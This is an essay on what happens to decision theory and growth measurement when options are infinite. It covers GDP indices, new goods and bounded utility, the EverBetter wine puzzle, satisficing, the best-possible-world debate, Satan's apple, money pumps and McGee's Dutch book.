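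Coherent preferences also don't guarantee that the index comes back to exactly 1. It can rise at some stages of a loop, fall at others and end up higher than it began. For smooth changes, this can't happen if the consumer's preferences are homothetic, meaning that if she prefers one bundle to another, she still prefers it when we double both. Real preferences aren't homothetic, since people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer. GDP also adds up the purchases of millions of people, whose combined spending can violate the strong axiom even if each person's choices satisfy it.

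If Ruth kept circling her three houses, the index would reach 10²⁰⁰ after about 4,830 years without her economy using any more atoms. This shows that a measured growth rate, projected far enough, need not describe any amount of stuff or satisfaction that the world would have to contain. It doesn't refute Hanson, because he was asking about living standards.

### New goods and the ceiling on utility

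Circles are an extreme case. A more ordinary reason why GDP and utility come apart is that people invent new goods. Trammell, in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, imagines a society, which he names after the Golden Horde, where the only thing to consume is horses. More horses make people better off, but only up to a limit. He thinks it plausible that a middle-class person in a rich country today is better off than anyone could be with unlimited horses and nothing else. (To set aside the pleasure of being richer than one's neighbours, he imagines giving everyone in the Horde more horses at once.)

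In Trammell's model, the utility from each product has its own limit, and total utility is the sum over all products. In one simple case, c units of a product give a utility of 1 − 1/c, the same formula as in Ruth's endless series of better lives with bounded utility. If all products cost the same, it is best to divide spending equally among them.

| Number of products | Total consumption | Utility |
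|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.999999 |
| 10 | 100 | 9 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 9.9999 |

The maximum benefit from consumption rises in proportion to the number of products. Consuming ten thousand times as much of a single product adds little, but 100 units across ten products are better than any quantity of one.

Some economists think a better measure of inflation would be enough to solve this problem. William Nordhaus proposed valuing a new kind of good by finding the income at which consumers would be just as happy without it. Trammell objects that there may be no such income. If no number of horses can make up for the lack of everything else, neither can any amount of money that buys only horses. He concludes that no single number for total consumption can compare societies with very different goods. Doubling the size of a loaf doesn't raise the ceiling, because people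 could already buy two loaves.

Trammell adds that if the range of products grows along with consumption, welfare per person can in principle grow without limit. But in a finite world, people will eventually run out of new products that differ enough to raise the ceiling on welfare. Until then, new products may matter much more than larger quantities of old ones.

Trammell and the economist Chad Jones develop the point with two examples in *When GDP Misleads* (2026). The first is Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich but died in 1836 of an infection that no money could then cure. The second is an economy that at first produces only food, with productivity rising by, say, 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and productivity in music rises by only 1% a year. As people get their fill of food, they spend more and more of their income on music, so GDP growth falls from 5%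 towards 1%. Without the quartet, GDP would have kept growing at 5% and would eventually have been any number of times higher. Yet people are better off with the quartet, since they can have music as well as food.

To measure living standards without GDP, Trammell and Jones use the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. The current American figure of $13.7 million means that a typical person would pay about $1,370 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk. What she would pay depends on how much she values the rest of her life and on how much she values a dollar:

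value of a statistical life = remaining lifetime utility ÷ utility of an extra dollar

Economists can't observe the utility of an extra dollar directly, but they can infer how fast it changes from how people save. If the interest rate is 5% and people discount the future at 1% a year, they will save until an extra dollar is losing about 4% of its utility a year. So the growth rate of lifetime utility equals the growth rate of the value of a statistical life, plus the discount rate, minus the interest rate. For the United States from 1940 to 2024, this gives 6.0 + 1 − 4.7 = 2.3% a year.

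At that rate, lifetime utility has risen about sevenfold. If the value of a statistical life has risen only in proportion to income, the increase is about fivefold. The usual method, which applies an unchanging utility function to consumption, gives only a doubling. Trammell and Jones suggest that new and better goods have raised the upper limit on utility.

Their estimates are sensitive to the interest rate, which they assume is one percentage point above the rate on short-term government debt. If the right figure is four points above it, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. Even on their preferred assumptions, it has fallen by about 0.5% a year since 1980, although GDP per person grew considerably over that period. The method shows more convincingly that welfare and GDP can diverge than how far they have diverged. Even a reliable sevenfold rise over 84 years would leave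 open whether there is a final ceiling.

### Steady growth from a constant flow of new goods

Standard growth models explain steady growth by assuming that the quantity, quality or variety of goods increases exponentially. Horii shows that growth can be steady without exponential increase in any of them. In his simplest example, one new medicine is introduced each period, costing 2 when new and 1 afterwards. Producers make one unit in each of its first two periods, which wipes out the disease, so nobody needs the medicine after that.

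| Medicine | Price now | Units made last period | Units made now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| One period old | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two periods old | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total value at current prices | | 2 | 3 |

GDP grows by 50% in this period and every later one. After ten periods the chained index has risen almost 58-fold, although the economy has never made more than two units of medicine at a time.

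Horii's full model has three requirements. New goods must keep arriving, though their number need not grow exponentially. Each good must get cheaper, allowing for quality, relative to newer ones. And people must spend only a limited share of their income on very old goods. Productivity in making each good improves fastest when the good is new, at a rate β, and then more and more slowly. Measured growth is the average rate of improvement, weighted by spending:

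g = β(ψ − ε)/(1 − ε)

Here ψ measures how much past improvements in making a good help with further ones, and ε measures how strongly demand responds to price. With Horii's illustrative values of 4% for β, 0.9 for ψ and 0.8 for ε, GDP grows by 2% a year forever. In standard models, a parameter like ψ must equal exactly 1, whereas in his, ψ only has to be greater than ε.

Whether people in such an economy become better off depends on why they abandon old goods. In the medicine example, they have one fewer disease each time. But prices and quantities would be the same if people were following a fashion for coats, enjoying each new coat for a while and then feeling embarrassed to wear it. In a version of the model where consumers simply prefer newer goods, their long-run utility stays constant while GDP keeps growing. Horii notes that advertising can raise measured growth even when the attraction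 of the new goods is illusory.

In Horii's basic model, where people go on enjoying the old goods, utility in the long run rises by the same amount each year. Horii also asks how much more money people would need today to be as well off as they will be later, when they can buy goods that don't yet exist. This sum grows faster than exponentially as the later date moves further away, and for a distant enough future no amount would be enough. So the same economy, with the same preferences, grows linearly by one measure, exponentially by another and faster than exponentially by a third.

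### What unending growth would reveal about preferences

Even if GDP grew every year forever, people's utility could still be bounded. In Trammell and Jones's economy without string quartets, food output grows by 5% a year while utility approaches its upper bound. Everyone prefers each year to the one before, so there is no best year. But a large enough risk of losing what they already have would outweigh all the growth still to come.

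Unending growth wouldn't show that people kept reaching states they preferred, since the coats or Ruth's three houses could produce it. Growth could also stop before people had everything they wanted, because they had run out of matter or ideas.

Growth figures do reveal preferences when there is a single consumer with fixed tastes and the agency uses the later year's prices. Each rise in the index then means that she prefers this year's bundle to last year's, so under unending growth she would prefer each year's bundle to the one before. By the finite argument, this could continue forever in a finite world only if her preferences contained a cycle.

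One person's fixed and acyclic preferences over bundles therefore could not explain an index that rose every year forever in a finite world. People's preferences might be cyclic, or their tastes might change. The index might be adding up gains to different people, or using prices that don't reveal what anyone prefers. Or people might care about the history of changes as well as the bundle they have now. We could not tell from the growth figures alone which of these was true.

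## Whether a choice can be rational when no option is best

Suppose Ruth's preferences contain no cycle, but no available state is best for her. Whatever she chooses, she could have chosen something she prefers. She still has to choose, and philosophers disagree about whether she can do so rationally.

### EverBetter wine

An ordinary fine wine improves for some years and then spoils, so there is a best time to drink it. In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves forever, and asked when we should drink it. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints the question.

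Suppose Ruth owns such a bottle, will live forever and loses nothing by waiting. She chooses a date now and keeps to it (deciding again every day raises further problems). The table gives two possible scales for her utility.

| When she opens the bottle | Utility n | Utility 1 − 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Day 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Day 100 | 100 | 0.99 |
| Day 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.9999 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

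On both scales, every date is worse than the next one, so no date is best. Never opening the bottle is worse than every date if Ruth's utility is n, and ties with day 1 for last place if her utility is 1 − 1/n. If she always waits for tomorrow's better wine, she never drinks it and gets the worst result. Her utility rises as the date gets later and then drops suddenly at "never", as it did when she kept postponing her move to the sea.

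How much she gives up by stopping depends on how her utility grows with waiting. If opening the bottle on day n gives her a utility of 1 − 1/n, she can open it on day 100 knowing that no later day would have added as much as 0.01. If it gives her a utility of n, there is no limit to how much a later day could have added.

### Saving for a splurge that never comes

Economists ran into the same problem when they asked how much a society should save. Koopmans, in *On the Concept of Optimal Economic Growth*, imagined a planner who compares paths of consumption over an endless future without discounting the welfare of later generations. Since total utility is usually infinite on such paths, he added up how far utility at each moment lies above or below the highest level the economy can sustain.

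Frank Ramsey had already found a solution for a population of constant size. Koopmans found that if the population grows forever, a best path still exists provided that every generation counts equally, regardless of its size. But if every person counts equally, he found that there is no best path unless the planner discounts the future.

*Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model* (Shiell 2005) explains why. Saving makes a splurge possible later, and the longer the planner waits, the more people there are to enjoy it. Suppose the population grows by 2% a year and the economy already has the capital per person that allows the highest sustainable consumption. Everyone gives up the price of one meal now, and the planner invests the money. At that level of capital, a small extra investment earns almost exactly enough to provide the same extra capital for each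 new person, so maintaining it requires almost no further cut in consumption.

If the planner lets people consume the extra capital after 35 years, twice as many people get a meal as gave one up. After 350 years, about a thousand times as many do. Waiting longer always increases the number of meals, but a planner who always waits never serves them. Koopmans called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". Similarly, Malinvaud found in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* that a planner who gives later utility more weight than earlier utility can always improve a programme by postponing the extra consumption.

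Koopmans concluded that an endless future puts "mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought", and that the planner must either discount the future or stop counting every person equally. Shiell's solution is to consider only paths on which consumption never falls. This rules out splurges, because consumption falls after them. There is then no reason to save for a splurge, and a best path exists again.

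Both solutions change what the planner is trying to achieve. It would be easier to question the assumption that the population can grow forever, or to plan for a limited period. But in Shiell's model, the best plan for a limited period uses up all the capital by the final date and leaves nothing for people born afterwards, so the planner would need a good reason for choosing that date.

### Why maximal options don't help

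Sen holds that people whose rankings are incomplete can rationally choose any maximal option, which is one that no other option is better than. A maximal option need not be optimal, which would require it to be at least as good as every other option.

Looking for a maximal date instead of an optimal one doesn't help with the wine. Ruth can compare any two dates, so a maximal date would also be optimal. But every date is strictly worse than the next, so no date is maximal or optimal.

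Jitendranath (2024), in *Optimization and Beyond*, points out that if no option is optimal, the person's ranking must contain either a cycle or a gap. That is true of the finite sets Jitendranath discusses, but Ruth's ranking of the dates has neither. Jitendranath suggests that a person caught in a cycle should treat all the options in it as equally good and pick any of them. If Ruth prefers house A to B, B to C and C to A, she can choose any of the three. She can't do the same with the dates, because any group she marks off as the top one will include some dates that are better than others. If Jitendranath is right, Ruth therefore has a way to choose when her preferences are cyclic but not when they are coherent.

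### Irrational whatever she does

The philosopher Roy Sorensen holds that if there is no best option, every choice is irrational. Suppose Ruth opens the bottle on day 100. She knew that day 101 would be better and that waiting the extra day had no downside. If those had been the only two dates available, choosing day 100 would clearly have been a mistake, and it is hard to see how adding even better dates could make it a sensible choice. The same reasoning applies to every other date, and never opening the bottle is no better.

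But when we call people irrational, we normally imply that they would have done better if they had reasoned well. Ruth could reason perfectly and still have no best date to choose, so criticising her for not choosing one would be like criticising a mathematician for being unable to name the largest whole number.

Sorensen's verdict of irrationality also applies equally to drinking the wine on day 10,000 and to never drinking it, although any sensible friend would tell Ruth to drink it at some point. He could reply that irrationality comes in degrees and that later dates are less irrational than earlier ones. But then Ruth would want the least irrational date, and there is none because a later date is always available.

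### Settling for a good enough date

Michael Slote argues that it can be rational to satisfice, which means choosing any option that is good enough. The idea comes from Herbert Simon, who used it to explain how people with limited powers of reasoning make decisions. As Jitendranath explains, Slote makes the more radical claim that satisficing can be rational in its own right, not just as a way of saving effort.

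Critics find satisficing hard to accept when the person has all her options ranked in front of her. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, can't see the point of taking a lower option, even if it is satisfactory. Pettit (1984), in *Satisficing Consequentialism*, thinks satisficing is irrational unless there is some further reason for it. Ruth has such a reason with EverBetter wine, because no date is best for drinking it, and if she refuses to settle for less than the best, she gets no wine at all.

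Somebody then has to decide what counts as good enough. Schmidtz describes how Jay Rosenberg listed the features he wanted in a house and decided to take the first one that had at least 85% of them. The first house he looked at had 85%, and he bought it. Rosenberg chose the figure himself, and 80% or 90% might have been just as reasonable. Jitendranath objects that any such threshold is arbitrary. Schmidtz doesn't know a precise definition of "good enough" either, and he observes that people's standards tend to rise with their expectations, which is awkward for Ruth because she can expect a wine as good as she likes.

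Thomas Hurka's *Satisficing and Substantive Values* distinguishes absolute from comparative thresholds. An absolute threshold is a fixed level of goodness beyond which a person need not improve things. A comparative threshold is a reasonable percentage of the largest improvement she could make. Ruth can use a comparative threshold only if her utility is bounded. If her utility is n, there is no largest improvement to take a percentage of. If it is 1 − 1/n, there is still no largest improvement, but she can aim for 99% of the upper limit of 1, which she reaches on day 100. She could use an absolute threshold on either scale, but she would have to choose the level herself.

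Suppose she settles on day 10,000, though she could just as easily wait until day 10,001. She has a good reason to choose some late date, because otherwise she will never drink the wine, but no reason to choose day 10,000 over day 10,001. A satisficer must say that she may stop at day 10,000 without such a reason.

People often choose without such a reason. In *Ties*, Weatherson (2024) describes a shopper, David, who takes a can of chickpeas from a full shelf. One of the cans is probably very slightly better, but he may take any undamaged can within easy reach, because finding the best one would take more effort than it is worth. Ruth can't say this about the wine, because she knows without any effort that day 10,001 is better.

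Ruth's choice also breaks a rule that economists often impose, that someone who picks an option from a large set should be willing to pick it from any smaller set that contains it. Ruth picks day 10,000 from all the dates, but if she could have only day 10,000 or day 10,001, she should pick day 10,001. The rule makes sense for someone who picks an option because nothing in the set is better, since nothing in a smaller set will be better either. That wasn't Ruth's reason for picking day 10,000, so she can reasonably break the rule. This also weakens the argument that she is irrational whatever she does, because she can have the best date when there are only two, but not when the dates never end.

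### Whether maximising was ever the right standard

Perhaps looking for the best option is a mistake. Pollock's *Against Optimality* argues for this view with a realistic example. An office robot can deliver a document to office 1 or office 2, and only one of them needs it. The values below are illustrative.

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Deliver to office 2 | 8 |
| Deliver to office 1 | 10 |
| Deliver to office 2, then recharge the battery | 13 |
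| Deliver to office 1, then recharge the battery | 15 |

Delivering to office 1 seems the robot's better choice, but delivering to office 2 and then recharging is better than just delivering to office 1. Delivering to office 1 and then recharging is better still, and the robot could improve that plan by adding another useful errand. We can almost always improve a plan by adding to it. If it were rational to adopt a plan only when no competing plan was better, it would hardly ever be rational to adopt any plan, which Pollock thinks is absurd.

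Pollock suggests judging a new plan by what it adds to the agent's master plan, which combines all the plans the agent has adopted but not yet carried out. An agent with no plans only has to ask whether the new plan is better than doing nothing. He says the aim should be to find good master plans and improve them as better ones come along.

By this standard, Ruth should adopt a plan to open the bottle on day 100, since that is better than having no plan. But she will immediately think of day 101, and then of day 102. Pollock's advice suits agents who have to search for improvements and can act on their current plans while they search. Ruth can think of an improvement whenever she likes, so she needs a further rule for when to stop.

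Pollock's robot also differs from Ruth in that it can keep improving its plans because they cover only part of what it will do. Pollock accepts that nobody could extend a plan for the whole of an agent's existence, but he thinks such plans are far too complicated for real agents to work out. The wine is a harder case for anyone who believes in maximising, because there is no best day to open the bottle even if Ruth has planned everything else in her endless life.

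### Costs and deadlines

In real life, waiting has costs. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each night that somebody steals the bottle. If Ruth plans to open it on day n, the bottle must survive n − 1 nights, so on the first scale her expected utility is:

n × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹

Ruth can now maximise in the usual way, because her expected utility rises until day 999, stays the same on day 1,000 and then falls. Those two days are equally good and better than all the others, with an expected utility of about 368. If her utility is instead 1 − 1/n, the best choice is day 32, with an expected utility of about 0.94.

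But a drawback to waiting restores a best option only if it eventually outweighs the improvements. Suppose instead that the wine's utility doubles every day. Waiting one more night then multiplies her expected utility by 2 × 0.999, or 1.998, so there is again no best date, despite the risk of theft.

Making decisions also takes effort. Slote argues that people who always try to get the most good possible suffer anxieties that more casual people avoid. Weatherson reports some evidence for this, including a study by Barry Schwartz and colleagues in which people who tried to maximise were less happy with their choices and their lives. Weatherson adds that researchers who classified maximisers differently found no such effect.

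Schmidtz thinks Slote's point counts only against seeking the best in every part of life. Someone who wants her life as a whole to go as well as possible will often settle for a satisfactory toothpaste, because she has better uses for the time it would take to compare brands.

There is an old objection to counting the effort of deciding as one of a decision's downsides. If Ruth has to work out how much thought a decision deserves, she also has to work out how much thought to give that question, and so on forever. Weatherson replies that she doesn't have to do these calculations. It is enough if her habits lead her to the choices the calculations would support.

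When circumstances don't determine a best option, Schmidtz says, people often set limits for themselves. A house hunter might decide to search for a month and to knock only on doors with "for sale" signs. Ruth could similarly decide to drink the wine on her sixtieth birthday and stop thinking about it. Schmidtz says, though, that people can set such limits only for the sake of a wider goal. The house hunter limits her search so that the rest of her life will go well. But a state, as defined at the start, already includes everything Ruth cares about. If she is choosing among an endless series of complete states, she has no wider goal to justify stopping at one of them.

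Costs and deadlines therefore explain why people seldom face this problem, but they don't solve it, because an immortal Ruth with a safe bottle would still have to choose a date.

### Creating a world when there is no best one

Philosophers of religion have discussed the same problem. If for every possible world there is a better one, a creator has no best world to create, just as Ruth has no best day to open the bottle.

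Gottfried Leibniz argued in his *Theodicy* (1710) that there must be a best possible world. He held that God does nothing without a sufficient reason. If there were no best world, God would have had no sufficient reason to create any particular world, and so would have created none. Since there is a world, Leibniz concluded that there is a best possible world and that God created it. He assumed that a choice cannot be rational when no option is best. Anyone who thinks that Ruth can rationally open her bottle on day 10,000 should reject this assumption.

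William Rowe used the lack of a best world to argue against the existence of God. His principle is that if an all-knowing being creates a world when it could have created a better one, a being morally better than it could exist. If there is no best world, an all-powerful creator could always have created a better world. Whichever world it creates, a morally better being could exist, so the creator is not perfect.

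Daniel and Frances Howard-Snyder replied in 1994 with a story about a creator called Jove. Jove rejects all the worlds that are not good enough to create and numbers the rest in order of increasing goodness, starting with 1. He presses a button on a device that picks a number at random and creates the corresponding world. Suppose it picks 777. Another creator, Juno, does the same, and her device picks 999. Juno has produced a better world, but only because she was luckier, so she is not morally better than Jove. If the Howard-Snyders are right, the fact that a creator could have made a better world does not show that there could be a better creator.

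Rowe answered that Jove's standards could have been higher. Jove was prepared to create world 1, and Rowe thought that a creator who refused to create anything below world 1,000 would be better. But however high one creator sets the minimum, another could set it higher. The Howard-Snyders can reply that once all the acceptable worlds are very good, raising the minimum doesn't make a creator morally better. The same disagreement arises over whether Ruth may stop at a date that is good enough.

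On the standard theory of probability, the random device can't give each of infinitely many worlds an equal chance. If every chance is the same number above zero, they add up to more than 1, and if every chance is zero, they add up to zero. The device could instead give world 1 a chance of 1/2, world 2 a chance of 1/4, world 3 a chance of 1/8 and so on. But Jove could then improve it by making it add 1 to whatever number it picks. He could repeat this forever, so there is no best device. Ruth would have the same difficulty if she tried to pick a date at random.

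### Whether to blame the preferences or the demand to maximise

The demand to maximise, as Davidson and colleagues put it, is to choose an option to which one prefers no other. Ruth can't meet it with the wine or when her preferences form a cycle. But a cycle can leave her without a best option among only three houses, whereas any finite set of dates for opening the wine has a best one, the latest.

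In a finite set of options, only a cycle can leave a person without a best one, so it makes sense to look for the fault in her preferences. In an infinite set, the lack of a best option can be due to the range of options instead. If Ruth knew that somebody would pour away the wine, which improves every day, after day 1,000, then with the same preferences her best option would be to open it on day 1,000. It would be strange if removing that deadline made her taste for better wine incoherent.

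Ruth would have a best date if she stopped caring about improvements after day 1,000. But if she did this only to have a best date, she would be changing what she cares about to fit a theory of choice. It is more reasonable to drop the demand to maximise when no option is best and keep it everywhere else.

Ruth would still have reason to avoid some choices. Never opening the bottle is a mistake on either scale, since every date after the first is better. Opening it on day 2 also seems foolish if she loses nothing by waiting for a much better wine. But there is no precise point at which the dates become late enough, so she has to choose one without being able to show that stopping there is better than waiting another day.

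## Whether endless improvements can be exploited as a cycle can

Ruth chose one date to drink her wine and kept to it. If she had decided again each day, she would always have preferred to wait and would never have drunk it. Her preferences contain no cycle, yet a series of apparent improvements would have left her with nothing, much as a money pump leaves a person with cyclic preferences poorer. If a dealer can exploit people just because they always want something better, then either such people are irrational after all or the money pump argument proves less than its supporters think.

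### Satan's apple

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2004) gives the clearest test case. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Eve may take and eat any pieces she likes, with no penalty if she takes finitely many. If she takes infinitely many, she still gets to eat them, but God expels her from the Garden of Eden.

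Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, gives the pieces sizes of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and sets each piece's utility equal to its size. The whole apple then has a utility of 1. Suppose that expulsion lowers utility by 1,000.

| Pieces Eve takes | Utility of the apple | Cost of expulsion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The first | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The first ten | 0.999 | 0 | 0.999 |
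| All | 1 | 1,000 | −999 |
| All the even-numbered ones | 0.333 | 1,000 | −999.667 |

Satan advises Eve to think about one piece at a time. Piece 1 gives her an extra 0.5. If she takes only finitely many of the other pieces, adding piece 1 doesn't get her expelled, and if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her anyway. So she does better with piece 1 whatever she does about the rest. The same reasoning applies to every other piece. If Eve follows it, she takes the whole apple and ends up with −999. She could do worse only by taking infinitely many pieces and leaving some behind.

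Eve's preferences seem faultless. Every outcome has a numerical utility, so her ranking is complete and transitive. Her utility is also bounded between −1,000 and 1.

If Eve has to decide about all the pieces at once, Satan's advice contains a mistake. Arntzenius and colleagues explain it with a person whose green trousers go better than any other pair with every combination of her other clothes. If she has finitely many outfits, one of them is best, and it must include the green trousers, because otherwise she could improve it by putting them on. This argument works only if there is a best outfit, and Eve has no best set of pieces. She can improve any finite set by adding a piece, and any infinite set is worse than taking nothing. So although each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, it doesn't follow that she should take them all. She should choose some large finite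 number, as Ruth did with the wine.

Deciding about the pieces one by one is harder. In Meacham's version, Satan offers the first piece after a minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that and so on, so Eve makes infinitely many decisions within two minutes. Whether she should take a piece depends on how she expects that decision to affect later ones. If she is confident that taking the first piece would lead her to take them all, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. But she should take each piece if she is certain that her decision about it will not affect her later ones.

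Arntzenius and colleagues accept that in this second case rationality requires Eve to get herself expelled. To make this easier to believe, they imagine infinitely many advisers deciding for her, each in a separate cubicle and responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so he helps Eve a little by taking piece 37. All the advisers reason this way, and together they get her expelled. If the advisers are alike, adviser 37's refusal would be a sign that the others were refusing too. Arntzenius and colleagues don't count this as a reason to refuse, because his refusal wouldn't cause theirs.

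The argument that Eve must ruin herself depends heavily on her certainty that taking one more piece has no effect on her chance of expulsion. Piece 10 is worth 1/1,024, so she should refuse it if she thinks taking it would raise that chance by even one in a million. For piece 20, an increase of one in a billion is enough. Anyone who had just taken nineteen pieces in a row would surely suspect that taking another could strengthen the habit enough to raise the risk by that much. The argument therefore applies only to someone very unlike a real person, but it can still show what rationality requires in principle.

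### A circle that closes at infinity

Eve's trouble comes from what philosophers call a discontinuity at infinity. Taking none of the pieces, the first piece, the first two, the first three and so on gives her utilities of 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, which approach 1. As n grows, the plan of taking the first n pieces approaches the plan of taking them all, because the two plans agree about those n pieces. But taking them all has a utility of −999, far below the limit of 1.

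Arntzenius and colleagues describe the same kind of drop with money. At 12:00 a bank offers a man ten numbered roubles if he then burns the lowest-numbered rouble he holds. It repeats the offer at 12:30, 12:45 and so on, making infinitely many offers before 1:00. Each offer he accepts leaves him nine roubles richer, so he has 9, then 18, then 27. At 1:00 he has none, because he burned rouble 1 at the first offer, rouble 2 at the second, and every other rouble in turn.

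A sudden drop of this kind lets a transitive ranking resemble a cycle. Eve prefers taking nothing to taking everything, the first piece to nothing, the first two pieces to the first, and so on. Each plan in this series is better than the one before, yet the series approaches the plan of taking everything, which is where it began. It returns there only in the limit, so no finite part of it is a cycle. This would be impossible if plans that were close enough together always had nearly the same utility, because Eve's utility would then have to keep rising and still come back to its starting value.

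A dealer could make money from this cycle. Suppose Eve holds a contract to take every piece, and the dealer offers to exchange it for other contracts. The table gives her gains and his prices in the same units of utility.

| Swap | Pieces in the new contract | Eve's gain before paying | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 999 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Third | 1 and 2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
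| Fourth | 1, 2 and 3 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

The dealer keeps offering swaps in the same way, faster and faster, so that he makes them all within two minutes. Each swap's price is lower than its gain, so each looks worthwhile. But the dealer adds every piece to Eve's contract at some point and never removes it after that. If she accepts every swap, she ends as she began, with a contract to take every piece, and has paid a total of 1.5.

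This is a problem for the money-pump argument against cyclic preferences, which assumes that a dealer can't pump a rational person. If Eve is rational and a dealer can pump her, that assumption is false, and being open to a money pump doesn't show that Ruth's cyclic preferences are irrational. To save the argument, its supporters have to show that Eve is irrational or explain why an infinite series of trades is different.

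### McGee's bets

In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee described a Dutch book against anyone whose utility is unbounded. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look favourable to a person but together guarantee a loss. Lopez-Wild gives a version with convenient numbers in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*. Somebody tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and Ruth may accept any of the bets below, with payoffs in units of utility.

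| Bet | Tails first on toss 1 (chance 1/2) | Toss 2 (1/4) | Toss 3 (1/8) | Toss 4 (1/16) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | −4 | +12 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | −12 | +32 | 0 | +1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −32 | +80 | +1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −80 | +1 |
| All bets | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

Bet 2, for example, has an expected value of −4 × 1/2 + 12 × 1/4 = 1. Bet 5 also pays 192 if tails first comes up on toss 5, and the later bets follow the same pattern. Every bet is worth 1 to Ruth on average, but if she accepts them all, she loses 1 however the coin lands. (If it never lands tails, which has a probability of zero, she loses 1 on the first bet and nothing on the others.)

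Suppose she accepts only the first ten bets. She wins 11,263 if tails first comes up on the tenth toss, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance, and otherwise loses 1, so her average gain is 10. Each further bet she accepts moves the prize to the next toss, more than doubles it, and raises her average gain by 1. Her expected gain therefore grows without limit as she accepts more bets, but if she accepts all of them, there is no toss left for the prize to be on, and her expected gain is −1.

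McGee concluded that a rational person's utility must be bounded. A bound does stop this series of bets, because each prize has to be more than double the last. Yudkowsky, in *Trust in Bayes*, replies that the bets pose no special problem for unbounded utility. A person who may name any whole number and receive that much utility also has no best choice, and she should just pick a number. A bound doesn't remove the difficulty either, because a person with bounded utility can still put off a reward forever, as Ruth could with the wine.

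Neel, a reader of the post, objected that this defeats the purpose of calculating expected values. People judge bets one at a time because they expect good separate decisions to make a good decision overall, and a bound on total utility guarantees this for bets. Neel is right that Ruth loses something if her utility is unbounded, because she can't hand each bet to a different assistant and trust the result. But a bound wouldn't help Eve, whose utility is already bounded. The loss from expulsion depends on the whole set of pieces, so she can't find it by evaluating any single piece.

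Lopez-Wild also denies that the infinite number of bets is to blame. If Ruth's running total stays within fixed bounds, the expected value of accepting all the bets equals the limit of the expected values of accepting the first one, the first two, the first three and so on. McGee's bets violate this condition because their payoffs are unbounded. So an infinite Dutch book that meets the condition might still reveal a mistake.

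Arntzenius and colleagues give a possible example. The archangel Gabriel believes that God will choose one of infinitely many planets and that each is equally likely, so he gives each planet an infinitesimal chance. For every planet n, Satan offers him a bet in which he pays 2 if God chooses that planet and receives 1/2ⁿ if not. Gabriel finds every bet favourable. But if he accepts them all, then whichever planet God chooses, he pays 2 on that bet and receives less than 1 in total from the others.

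Lopez-Wild argues that Gabriel's beliefs are irrational, because he could have avoided this kind of loss by giving the planets ordinary probabilities that add up to 1. Arntzenius and colleagues think he may be perfectly rational. The two sides disagree about whether an infinite Dutch book can ever show that someone is irrational, but they agree that McGee's doesn't.

### Whether the inability to commit is an excuse

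Eve could escape if she could bind herself irrevocably at the start to a plan, such as taking the first million pieces and no others. Announcing the plan wouldn't be enough, because after the millionth piece she would still prefer to take one more. The binding would also have to be extremely reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with observing that if Eve retained an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she would take infinitely many of them with probability 1.

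Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if Eve can't bind herself, she suffers because she lacks a useful power, not because she is irrational. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens' song to change what he wanted. Eve needs to bind herself even though her wants never change.

Arntzenius and colleagues have a second reason for dismissing infinite Dutch books. A Dutch book is evidence of irrationality only if someone who finds each bet favourable is committed to finding the whole package favourable. Eve finds every piece of the apple worth taking, but that doesn't commit her to finding the whole apple worth taking. Favourable bets can combine into a terrible package in the same way. They infer that Dutch books have no force when the number of bets is infinite.

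Meacham rejects the principle that a bad result doesn't count against a theory of choice if it arises only for people who can't bind themselves. An Eve who can bind herself has extra options, so she faces a different decision, and doing well there doesn't make the theory's advice to the original Eve any better. Knowing everything would also be useful, but nobody excuses a theory for giving bad advice to people who don't know everything.

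The excuse also covers behaviour that seems plainly foolish. In an example Meacham takes from Reed Richter, a man knows that Death has predicted whether he will go to Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting for him there. He is tired, thirsty and an hour's walk from each city, and jackals will eat him if he is still outside at nightfall, in five hours. As he walks towards either city, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so he turns round. If he always acts on his current estimate of which city is safer, he spends four hours walking to and fro before hurrying to the nearer one. He would go straight to a city if he could bind himself to do so, so the principle implies that his wasted hours don't count against the theory he followed.

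The same principle would excuse cyclic preferences, since Ruth could keep house A for free by binding herself to refuse all the dealer's offers. Anyone who excuses Eve because she can't bind herself must therefore excuse Ruth too.

Meacham accepts a weaker excuse, that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if no rule of choice could avoid it without binding. But some rules would let Eve avoid the bad result without binding herself. Under one of them, she acts at every point as she would have bound herself to act at the start. If she is content with any plan that comes within 0.001 of the upper limit of 1, she could plan to take the first ten pieces and then refuse the eleventh, even though she could still take it.

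Meacham admits that this rule has awkward results of its own. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but expects to start drinking if he goes. The best plan is to go and stay sober, so the rule requires him to go. It also requires Eve to refuse a piece of apple that, by her own calculation, would only benefit her.

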